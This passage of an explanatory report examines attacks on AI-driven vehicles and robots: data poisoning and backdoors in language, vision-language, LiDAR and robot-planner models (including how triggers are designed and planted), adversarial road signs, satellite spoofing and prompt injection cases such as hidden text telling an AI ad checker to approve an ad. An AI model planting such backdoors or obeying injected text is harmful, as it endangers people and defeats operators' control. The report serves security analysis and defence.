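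Separate collision avoidance works similarly on a vehicle. A simple program reads its own sensor and can brake regardless of the main model's output. A patch designed to fool the main camera has no effect on a radar. The two systems need separate sensors and preferably separate computers. The main model must not be able to turn off the safety system the way the command in the Go2 firmware could.

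Speed limits and collision avoidance don't prevent every kind of harm, since a robot can mix dangerous chemicals slowly and without hitting anything. A plan checker can catch some of these cases by simulating the next movements and rejecting those that enter a forbidden area or bring two listed chemicals together. This is easier with a modular system, which produces a whole path, than with a vision-language-action model that returns only the next few movements. A second AI model could judge the purpose of the task, but if it uses the same camera image, the same adversarial patch may fool both models. The most reliable protection against some actions, such as shooting, is to build the robot without the tool they require.

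Research on these safeguards still has large gaps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) found much room for work on preventing incidents and on robots that physically interact with people. A Carnegie Mellon University article (Lindahl, 2025) describes a study in which every language model tested failed safety scenarios for home robots. The researchers called for independent certification, as in aviation or medicine. Certification would be more useful if it covered the whole robot, because a new model or gripper can make an earlier test irrelevant.

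### When stopping is dangerous

Many robots usually respond to danger by stopping, but "stopping" can mean several things. Cutting the power may make an arm drop what it is holding, a legged robot fall over, or a drone crash. If the motors brake and hold their position instead, the arm doesn't drop anything, but it may keep someone pinned against a table. The arm may therefore need to release its grip or move back slowly, and a drone needs enough battery left to land.

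A vehicle also has to choose where to stop. The delivery vehicle can usually stop safely beside a pavement, but not on a railway crossing, in front of a fire station or just after a bend on a fast road. In those places it should keep moving slowly to a safer spot, which requires at least one working sensor. If an attacker has disabled every sensor, an immediate stop may be the least bad choice. Engineers need to decide in advance what the vehicle should do in each situation, because a model under attack may be the least reliable part of the system.

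Attackers can also use a robot's safety responses to stop it. Someone could play a false warning such as "Stop, child behind you" near a robot that obeys spoken alerts. If the developer trains the model to be less likely to act on such warnings, the robot may ignore a real one. A separate sensor that checks for a child would help the robot avoid both mistakes. When stopping is safe, the robot should stop before it checks. A robot carrying boiling water or crossing a road may have to check while it keeps moving.

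## How can training data, models and sensors be compromised before use?

An attacker can tamper with the data, models or sensors that a system's builders buy or download, months before the system is running. The operator of the delivery vehicle might then install a weakness with a routine update, so the attacker wouldn't need a laser.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, while a backdoor lets it behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

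To plant a backdoor, the attacker takes some ordinary examples, adds the trigger to each and replaces the correct answer with the one they want. The developer unknowingly trains on these examples along with the clean ones, so the computer will

minimise [the sum of L(f(x), y) over clean examples] + [the sum of L(f(x + t), y*) over poisoned examples].

Here t is the trigger and y* is the attacker's answer. A large model can make both sums small by giving the usual answers to ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer whenever it detects the trigger. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so none of them pairs it with a correct answer.

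A model with a backdoor looks normal in ordinary tests because they rarely include the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it.

Checking the labels doesn't always reveal poisoned training data. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, and the model learns to treat the trigger as evidence for that label. *Mirage* (2026) describes such an attack on LiDAR object detectors, which has so far been shown only in simulation.

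### Phrases, patches and clusters of points

A backdoor trigger in text can be a rare word, which always reaches the model intact. In an image, it can be a small patch or something less visible. The six attacks in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) include one that places a square of random noise in a corner of the image and another that slightly warps the whole image.

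In a model that takes both images and text, the combination of the two inputs can trigger a backdoor even when neither would alone. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the trigger is a mismatch between the picture and the question. A filter that checks each input separately would find nothing suspicious.

A LiDAR trigger has to return enough laser pulses to form a recognisable cluster of points. If a sensor's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a 20 × 30 cm plate 30 metres away would return only about three points. Early attacks therefore used bulky objects on a car's roof, such as an exercise ball 80 cm across.

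A robot's own posture can trigger a backdoor. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's state, which includes its joint positions, as the trigger and reports attack success rates above 90% when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models seemed safer because they train on more text. The work was done at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

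Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and random tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 counted as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work.

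For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attack had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, one that needed 250 documents on the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 on the largest, which trained on nearly 22 times as much text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

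Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and a more complicated behaviour may take more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest models on the market have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the number of examples needed may not stay constant for them.

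### Is there similar evidence for images and 3D data?

Poisoning a small share of the training data can also compromise models that learn from images and captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they added a small patch to 300 of 3 million training images and gave those images false captions, the model assigned the chosen wrong label to patched images about half the time.

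Carlini and Terzis also tried to make the model mislabel one particular picture, which is easier. Three poisoned examples among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. They conclude that the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison. But the attack on it used five times as many poisoned examples and succeeded half as often, so these figures don't show what was found for language models, that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

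Attacking a vision-language model during fine-tuning seems to require poisoning a larger share of the examples. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), several image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the examples were poisoned but became highly reliable at about 5%. For 3D data, two of the best-known recent attacks poisoned about 560 scenes, or 15% of a training set of 3,712. Testing whether the 250-document result extends to 3D data would require repeating such attacks on much larger datasets with the same number of poisoned scenes.

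### Backdoors in camera-LiDAR detectors

Both of those attacks come from a group at Clemson University. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the trigger only in the camera image. Many fusion systems use camera features only where a LiDAR point lands on the picture. This discards most of a small patch, and the remaining pixels differ from scene to scene. The researchers therefore gave the patch a single colour and placed it on the part of the car where LiDAR points are densest.

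The BadFusion backdoor was designed to make the detector draw too small a box around the car. It succeeded 95.28% of the time on the fusion model MVX-Net, 90.54% on Focals Conv-F and 92.44% on EPNet. Three older camera backdoors succeeded less than 8% of the time on Focals Conv-F, but two of them worked as well as BadFusion on EPNet, so fusion protected some models much better than others. On clean data, MVX-Net's precision fell from 93.75 to 88.65, which a careful buyer might notice. The other two models did slightly better than before.

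MVX-Net learned to respond to a camera trigger even though it had seemed to rely mainly on LiDAR in the tests with delayed data. Knowing which sensor a model normally relies on therefore doesn't reveal which sensor's data could trigger a backdoor.

BadFusion was tested on edited images. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, used a real object, a reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sticker on a car's rear window. They simulated how the plate would scatter laser light at different angles and distances, added the simulated points to the training data, and then recorded about 500 samples of camera and LiDAR data outdoors. The attack success rate was 95.91% on MVX-Net and 90% to 94% on three LiDAR-only detectors. When the goal was to hide the car completely, the rate was 95.33% on one of those detectors.

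Many of the resizing figures match whole numbers out of 49 (95.91% is 47 of 49), so the tests may have covered fewer objects than the 500 samples suggest. The paper also doesn't state how much a box had to shrink to count as a success. Similar stickers made of paper succeeded 46% to 51% of the time, roughly what chance would produce if any shrinkage counted. The gap between the success rates of the paper stickers and the reflective plate is better evidence that the backdoor worked than the plate's rate alone.

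### Backdoors in robots

Robot datasets are much smaller than collections of web text, so a few poisoned examples make up a larger share of the training data. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a real robot arm to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean recordings and three poisoned ones. With a normal instruction, the arm completed the task about half the time. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the arm moved to a fixed position and failed in all 90 trials.

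One poisoned recording lowered success with the trigger from 50% to 6.7%. The backdoor accounts for only part of that drop, because the unfamiliar trigger word also lowered the clean model's success to 27.8%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaces five of 500 simulated demonstrations to teach the robot a movement chosen by the attacker, rather than just to stop it.

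In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University attacked a robot's task-planning language model without changing the model itself. Many robots can share one model on a server, and each robot adds its own soft prompt, a short list of trained vectors that adapts the model to that robot's job. The researchers put a backdoor in these vectors by poisoning about 10% of their training data.

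The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. The planner produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases with a trigger, and behaved safely in at least 99.4% of cases without one. With 20 triggers, even the least effective worked 98.1% of the time. When the researchers chose 20 trigger words by hand, ordinary words set off the harmful plan up to 40.3% of the time, which would soon expose the attack. Optimising the words reduced this to 1.6%. In a demonstration, a real robot arm followed a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand.

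*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence from the same university, uses a second language model to check the plan, so it can work even when the trigger is unknown. The software first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The second model then checks one action at a time while the software tracks what has changed. This should help the model detect, for example, that a cup someone is about to drink from had bleach in it ten steps earlier.

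PROTEA helped weaker judges, but it made stronger ones flag too many harmless plans. When Grok-3-mini was shown the whole plan at once, it caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, and 92.9% of its alarms were correct. With PROTEA, it caught 94.6%, but only 68.9% of its alarms were correct. Harmful plans would be much rarer in a real home than in this test, so an even larger share of alarms would be false. The researchers also inserted the harmful steps into existing plans instead of using a backdoored planner to generate them, and they assumed the judge could be trusted.

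### One encoder in many products

Most companies download an existing image encoder rather than train their own, and connect it to a language model, often without changing it. An attacker who alters a popular encoder can therefore affect products whose developers never handled any poisoned data.

The attacker trains the encoder to keep its output vectors for ordinary images close to the original encoder's, so that products built on it work as before. For images with the trigger, the attacker trains it to produce vectors close to those of a different scene, such as an empty road. The language model receives only the vectors, so it cannot recover what was in the picture.

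*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) attacks two popular encoders and measures the effects in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are built on them. It plants the backdoor using 5,000 images, far fewer than the hundreds of millions used to train CLIP.

A backdoor in a model doesn't always carry over to systems built on it. Carlini and Terzis found cases in which the trigger worked on CLIP itself but not on a classifier trained on its output. If the backdoor does carry over, comparing two products that use the same encoder gives little protection. A delivery vehicle and a parcel scanner, for example, could misread the same picture in the same way.

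### Sensors and parts from abroad

Hardware can also arrive with a hidden function. For example, a LiDAR's software could delete the points on an object after receiving a certain signal. The result would look like a removal attack, but timing randomisation and fingerprinting would not help because the sensor itself would produce the false data.

The US government mainly fears that Chinese vehicle parts could send recordings of streets, people and military sites to China, and that a supplier could remotely disable or take over vehicles, perhaps on the Chinese government's orders. A LiDAR sensor without a radio can't enable either on its own, so the risk depends heavily on which other parts of the vehicle it can communicate with.

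In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule, effective that March, on connected passenger vehicles. It bans certain communication and automated driving software with ties to China or Russia from model year 2027, and communication hardware from model year 2030. It exempts hardware used only for sensing, including LiDAR and radar. It also exempts most open-source software, so it may not cover a downloaded image encoder.

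Congress has restricted Chinese LiDAR separately, through a defence law passed in December 2024 that bars the Defense Department from buying or operating it from mid-2026. The department had already put Hesai, a leading Chinese LiDAR maker, on its list of Chinese military companies. Hesai denies military ties and sued, but a federal judge upheld the listing in July 2025. The SAFE LiDAR Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in December 2025, would phase out Chinese LiDAR much more widely.

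The public case for these measures is based more on what suppliers could do than on proven tampering. In 2025, the Oslo transport operator Ruter tested a Chinese Yutong bus and found that the manufacturer had remote access for updates and diagnostics and could in theory use it to stop the bus. Ruter found no sign of misuse. Remote access is a weakness, but many vehicles have it, regardless of where they are made. However, a dormant backdoor would leave no evidence until someone used it, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

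### What a buyer can check

Data provenance, a record of who supplied each example and how it has changed since, is most useful for small datasets. The poisoned recordings in the Lego experiment repeated a single camera frame for 15 seconds, so anyone who watched all 323 recordings would probably have noticed them. Bühler and Schutera point out that a community collection of robot data already contained about 22,900 recordings, which is harder, but not impossible, to check by hand.

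Finding poisoned documents is much harder in web text. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model in the 250-document study would have trained on about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of these would produce 155,000 false alarms in a search for 250 documents. Using a trusted source isn't enough either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia.

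Developers can look for triggers before training and remove suspicious examples. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tries to do this for CLIP. After training, a tester can search, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give that label to almost any image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. This search is harder with a language model, which has no short list of possible answers to test. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), methods used after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. Customers of a closed model therefore have to rely on its developer to run these tests.

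Al Nahian and colleagues argue that an attacker can also make detection harder by planting many triggers, which spreads out the statistical signal that detectors look for, but they left a formal test of defences to later work. *BadFusion* survived added noise, image compression and a change to the training method, but none of these was designed specifically to remove it.

A digital signature shows that a model file is exactly what its publisher released. Signing takes little effort and is worthwhile because it prevents someone from swapping the file on a download site or during an update. But if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

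A component inventory lists the models, datasets, software and hardware in a product. If researchers find a backdoor in an encoder, the operator can use the inventory to look up which vehicles contain that encoder and replace it, though an inventory can't detect backdoors. The list has to include the components of each model, since an entry such as "vision-language model, version 3" doesn't show whose encoder the model uses. The Commerce Department proposed requiring manufacturers to submit hardware and software inventories under its connected-vehicle rule, but dropped the requirement from the final version.

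## How well do laboratory attacks work on products in use?

Most researchers attack models they can download, but carmakers keep theirs secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether printed attacks on road signs also work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which car gave which result.

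### Thirty attacks on four cars

The researchers looked for published attacks that had hidden a physical sign from a model the attacker hadn't seen, and found three: RP₂ from 2018, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. They optimised each attack on two public object detectors and printed versions for stop signs and 25 mph signs, which gave six patterns for each kind of sign. Of the four cars, one recognises both kinds of sign, one only stop signs and two only speed limits. Testing six patterns on each of these five functions gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright sun.

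Two of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other 28 failed in every run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar academic models in the original papers. FTE had the best published rate, 89.8%, and its creators had reported fooling a commercial car, but it fooled none of these four.

With only three runs, an attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing every time. The researchers also judged success by the sign on the driver's display, so the tests don't show whether a car would have driven through a junction. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted every car sold by five brands and tested only one model from each of four.

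An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success with altered speed limit signs against one commercial system and described this as the first such result. Wang and colleagues had no success with speed limit signs on any of three cars, so success against one car is evidently a poor predictor of success against another.

### What a car's memory of signs changes

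Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a phantom sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach to the sign has m parts, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate in part i. In simplified form, the corrected rates are

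hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creating a phantom sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five parts, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time because it must succeed in all five, while creating a phantom sign works about 97% of the time because it needs to succeed in only one. The usual method, averaging over all frames, would give 50% for both.

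Wang and colleagues applied the correction to the three hiding attacks, using academic models and printed stop signs outdoors:

| Attack | Combinations that fooled a car on sale | White-box: average / corrected | Black-box: average / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 1 of 10 | 56.8% / 6.6% | 42.6% / 14.5% |
| SIB | 1 of 10 | 87.1% / 45.1% | 38.9% / 12.4% |
| FTE | 0 of 10 | 47.5% / 5.2% | 35.7% / 11.0% |

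The corrected black-box rates are much closer to the cars' results. But memory can't fully explain those results, because the only car that was fooled has memory, and the car without it was never fooled. The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so it would have far fewer chances to detect the sign in traffic.

The correction also counts an attack as failed when the sign is detected too late for the car to stop. In the white-box test, RP₂ hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to brake, so recognising the sign at 7 metres would be too late. RP₂'s corrected success rate would be higher if only detections that left room to stop counted as failed attacks.

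Phantom signs look like the bigger problem. SIB's corrected rate for them was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in the black-box test. Wang and colleagues didn't test phantom signs on the four cars, so it's still unclear how well they work on cars with this kind of memory.

Perception errors don't always affect a car's steering or braking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on a complete driving system. But it also cites work in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

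### Interference with satellite positioning

Outside the laboratory, people already jam and spoof satellite positioning on a large scale. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one transmitter can affect many flights and the ICAO count stops before 2025.

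The evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of individual incidents:

- **May 2025:** the ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) discusses the grounding together with a Georgia Tech study of ship data.
- **January 2026:** seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach at night had trouble with GPS, according to Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*.
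- **November 2026:** interference affected Dutch aviation. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) suspects a Russian ship, but nobody has established who was responsible.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November, that attacks on aviation's communications systems, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and put safety at airports at risk. Those systems include more than satellite positioning. Insurers are also worried, according to RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026).

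Many of these accounts come from people with something to promote. Goward runs the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for alternatives to GPS. Aviation Week's *Skyband Puts Numbers To GPS Jamming Faced By Business Aviation* relies on data from a company that sells jamming alerts to pilots. In *No direction home*, Combs (2026) describes a surge in navigation problems and presents a remedy from the head of TrustPoint, a satellite navigation company. These interests don't make the incidents doubtful, but they are a reason to want official counts for the past two years.

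### Is it the most common attack on spatial sensing?

Among recorded attacks, interference with satellite positioning is probably the most common outside research, with tens of thousands of events. LiDAR spoofing, mirrors and striped patterns are known from researchers' experiments. Even the LiDAR attack on a car at 60 km/h took place on a private road.

Part of the difference comes from who can see the attack. Ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, so an outsider can notice when dozens of them appear to jump inland at once. If someone flooded a delivery vehicle's LiDAR, only the operator would have the data, and a technician might mistake the attack for a sensor fault.

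"Attack" may also be the wrong word for many of the events. Armed forces jam satellite signals to stop drones and missiles, and nearby civilian ships and aircraft can no longer determine their positions. A delivery vehicle in range could have the same problem, but because the jamming isn't aimed at civilians, the number of events is a poor guide to how many people want to attack civilian vehicles.

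### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Researchers have shown that image-based prompt injection works on real products. Simon Willison describes how the browser maker Brave put nearly invisible text in an image on a web page and took a screenshot of it in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The assistant treated the text as instructions. The security company Trail of Bits did the same with text that appears only after software shrinks an image, according to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*. Both companies attacked the products to expose the weakness.

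The evidence of criminal use concerns text-based attacks. In a study from April 2026, Google searched a web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month for phrases typical of prompt injection. A Gemini model judged the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI agents stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, mostly with crude methods. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts. The search excluded most social media and missed injections that didn't match a known pattern.

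*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case with a clearer criminal motive. A page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount contained hidden text telling an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using such injections, but it knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled an ad checker in use. Injections are also hard to count, because a simple search could include harmless text such as the note at the top of Unit 42's own article, which tells AI agents not to follow the examples below.

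Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports similar findings from another security company, Forcepoint. So there is good evidence that criminals have attempted attacks through text, but neither Google nor Unit 42 documents a criminal success through a picture or a screenshot. The usual hiding methods wouldn't work on an agent that only sees the screen, because text shrunk until it is invisible doesn't appear in a screenshot. Attackers have little reason to change methods while most assistants still read the page's text.

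### Waymo's record without an attacker

The driverless taxi company Waymo offers the best data on how a system with several kinds of sensor performs in ordinary use. By the company's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected from human drivers on comparable roads. The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

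An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

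The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had trouble. In November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another seemed to try to get round a police traffic break. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

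Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May and again in November, after the company had taken corrective action. No tampering was involved in these incidents. Cars with a record of 271 million miles can therefore still fail repeatedly in a situation that any road user might meet. An attacker could deliberately look for such situations.

The crash data also put an upper limit on the harm attacks can have done. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes from all causes. Even if attackers had caused all of them, which is very unlikely, the cars would still have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the figures don't cover attacks that made a car stop without hurting anyone, and they don't show what would happen if more people tried to attack the cars.

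### Why there may be so few recorded attacks

If few people report attacks on cameras, LiDAR or robots, the attacks may rarely work, few people may be trying, or operators may not recognise them. In simplified form, the number of recorded attacks is

N × s × r,

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed and r is the share of successes that someone recognises and reports. Ten recorded attacks a year could mean 10,000 attempts with s = 1% and r = 10%, or 100 attempts with s = 20% and r = 50%. The first operator needs better detection and the second needs a better defence.

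The tests on cars support the idea that s is low, at least for stickers that hide signs. Some evidence also suggests that attackers have weak incentives. Google argues that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unreliable. Someone who wants to stop a delivery vehicle can simply stand in front of it, which is easier than spoofing its LiDAR. Where the motive is strong, as with armies facing drones or sellers of fake glasses, people do attempt attacks. If weak incentives are what protect these systems now, that protection could disappear quickly as agents handle more money and vehicles carry more goods.

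Poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out, because an undetected attack may leave no evidence. A sticker can be gone by the time anyone investigates, and a successful prompt injection can look normal to the user, as it usually did in the public competition.

### What incident reports would have to record

US rules require companies to report only some of the data an analyst would need. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, mainly so that it can track defects and enforce recalls. They don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily but others don't, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate their crash rates. The institute's researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, and they judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes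 on public roads would normally have been reported to the police.

Crash reports also miss most of the possible effects of an attack, such as a phantom wall that keeps a delivery vehicle at the kerb for an hour. To estimate s, operators would have to record failed attempts and harmless disruptions as well as accidents. To see whether incentives are changing, they would need the apparent motive and the number of attempts per mile driven or per agent task.

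Operators cannot estimate r, the share of attacks they recognise, from field reports, because those reports contain only the attacks someone recognised. They could measure it by staging harmless attacks without warning the people who monitor the fleet. If those people recognise 10 out of 100, r is about 10%. When a fleet records no attacks in 100 million miles, its operator can rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of more than about three recognised attacks over that distance. If r is 10%, the true rate could be as high as about 30 attacks over the same distance, and if r is 1%, about 300.

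Investigators would also need the raw sensor data from before and during an incident, the software version and the outputs of each module. For an AI agent, they would need the exact screenshot it received and a record of the actions it took. Without this evidence, an attack using a sticker that was later removed looks like an ordinary detection error, and an injected instruction looks like the assistant's own mistake. The report form should allow "cause unknown", since a company that has to choose between "attack" and "malfunction" will probably choose the one it can prove. Keeping these recordings intrudes on the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the incident, because it stores their faces, front doors and messages.

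## How do security requirements differ between language, vision and spatial sensing?

The company that runs the delivery vehicle has to protect its language model, cameras and spatial sensors in different ways. The language model should follow instructions only from people authorised to give them. The camera system should recognise objects in the street even when someone has tampered with their appearance. LiDAR, radar and satellite positioning should deliver genuine measurements on time.

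| Question | Language | Vision | Spatial sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply the input? | Customers, and anyone who writes text the model reads | Anyone who can put something in view | Anyone in range with suitable equipment |
| What access does an attacker need? | An account, a web page or a sign | A printer or projector, and a spot the camera sees | A laser, transmitter or mirror, usually nearby |
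| Would a person notice? | Only by reading everything the model reads | Often, but few would recognise an attack | Rarely, except for mirrors and printed patterns |
| How fast must the system respond? | Within seconds | Within about a tenth of a second | Within about a tenth of a second |
| What counts as failure? | Obeying the wrong person | Missing, inventing or mislabelling an object | A false measurement, or a true one that is out of date |
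| What can engineers check? | Who asked for an action, and whether they may | Error rates on a stated set of scenes | Signatures, age and physical plausibility |
| Can anyone undo an error? | Often, but not once a secret is out | Only before the vehicle acts on it | Only before the vehicle acts on it |

### Access and visibility

An attacker can target a language model from a distance through a web page or an email, and can repeat the attempt with almost no effort or expense. A security requirement for the language model therefore has to specify how many attempts the model should withstand.

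Someone attacking a camera has to place an object in its view in person, but a printed pattern costs little and stays there for every vehicle that passes. If the whole fleet uses the same detector, a pattern that fools one vehicle will probably fool the others. A LiDAR spoofer has to keep a laser aimed at one moving vehicle, while a transmitter that interferes with satellite navigation affects every receiver in range.

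Bystanders are unlikely to recognize any of these attacks. People can't see a LiDAR's infrared pulses or a false satellite signal, and someone who sees a sticker on a stop sign will probably take it for vandalism. A customer could notice a suspicious sentence in a chat but would miss one on a sign that only the vehicle reads.

### Time and reversibility

A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 3 metres to stop. Each tenth of a second spent on a check before braking adds half a metre. A two-second check would add 10 metres, which is too slow for detecting pedestrians. A customer who has asked for a change of address would hardly notice the same delay, so the operator can protect the language model with slower checks, such as a second model or a phone call.

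Checks on sensor data need a far lower false-alarm rate than checks on customers' requests, because there are far more scans than requests. A LiDAR that makes ten scans a second produces 288,000 in an eight-hour day. If the operator accepts one false alarm a day, a check on each scan can wrongly reject only one in 288,000. With the same limit, a check on requests can wrongly reject one in 50 if customers make 50 requests a day.

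The operator can often undo the effects of a language error by retrieving a misdelivered parcel or refunding a payment, but can't take back a gate code that the model has revealed. Some errors also persist after the attack. An article by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, points out that an instruction written to an agent's permanent memory affects every later conversation that draws on it. False LiDAR points can cause a similar problem if the vehicle saves them in its map. If a wrong label or distance leads to a collision, correcting the data afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

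### What engineers can check

The same sentence can be legitimate or an attack depending on who wrote it. "Leave the parcel at number 12" is a valid instruction from the customer, but not from a stranger who writes it on a piece of cardboard. If the system keeps track of who wrote what, ordinary software can check whether an instruction is legitimate without understanding it.

No such rule works for a camera image. Whether a pedestrian is in the road doesn't depend on who printed the pattern on their shirt. A digital signature on the image doesn't help either, because the pattern is real and the camera recorded it accurately. The only way to find out how well a detector copes with such patterns is to test it. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent scenes without a miss, and the result applies only to scenes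 like the ones tested.

Spatial measurements allow stricter checks because they have to obey physics. For example, a slow vehicle can't jump 10 metres between two scans. Cryptography can show who produced a satellite message, and a timestamp can show when a sensor took a measurement. Rebroadcast signals and mirrors can still get past some of these checks, but an engineer can state exactly what each check excludes.

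### What each kind of data reveals

Attackers may want to extract information from a system rather than mislead it. Language research has paid relatively little attention to this. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing and found that 38 addressed truthfulness and only nine addressed privacy. The workshop's idea of trust has also shifted from auditing a model's decisions to controlling what it does under attack.

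Text usually reveals details that someone wrote down, such as a name, an address or a gate code, and an operator can search for these and remove many of them. Photographs and spatial data can reveal things that nobody wrote down or meant to share.

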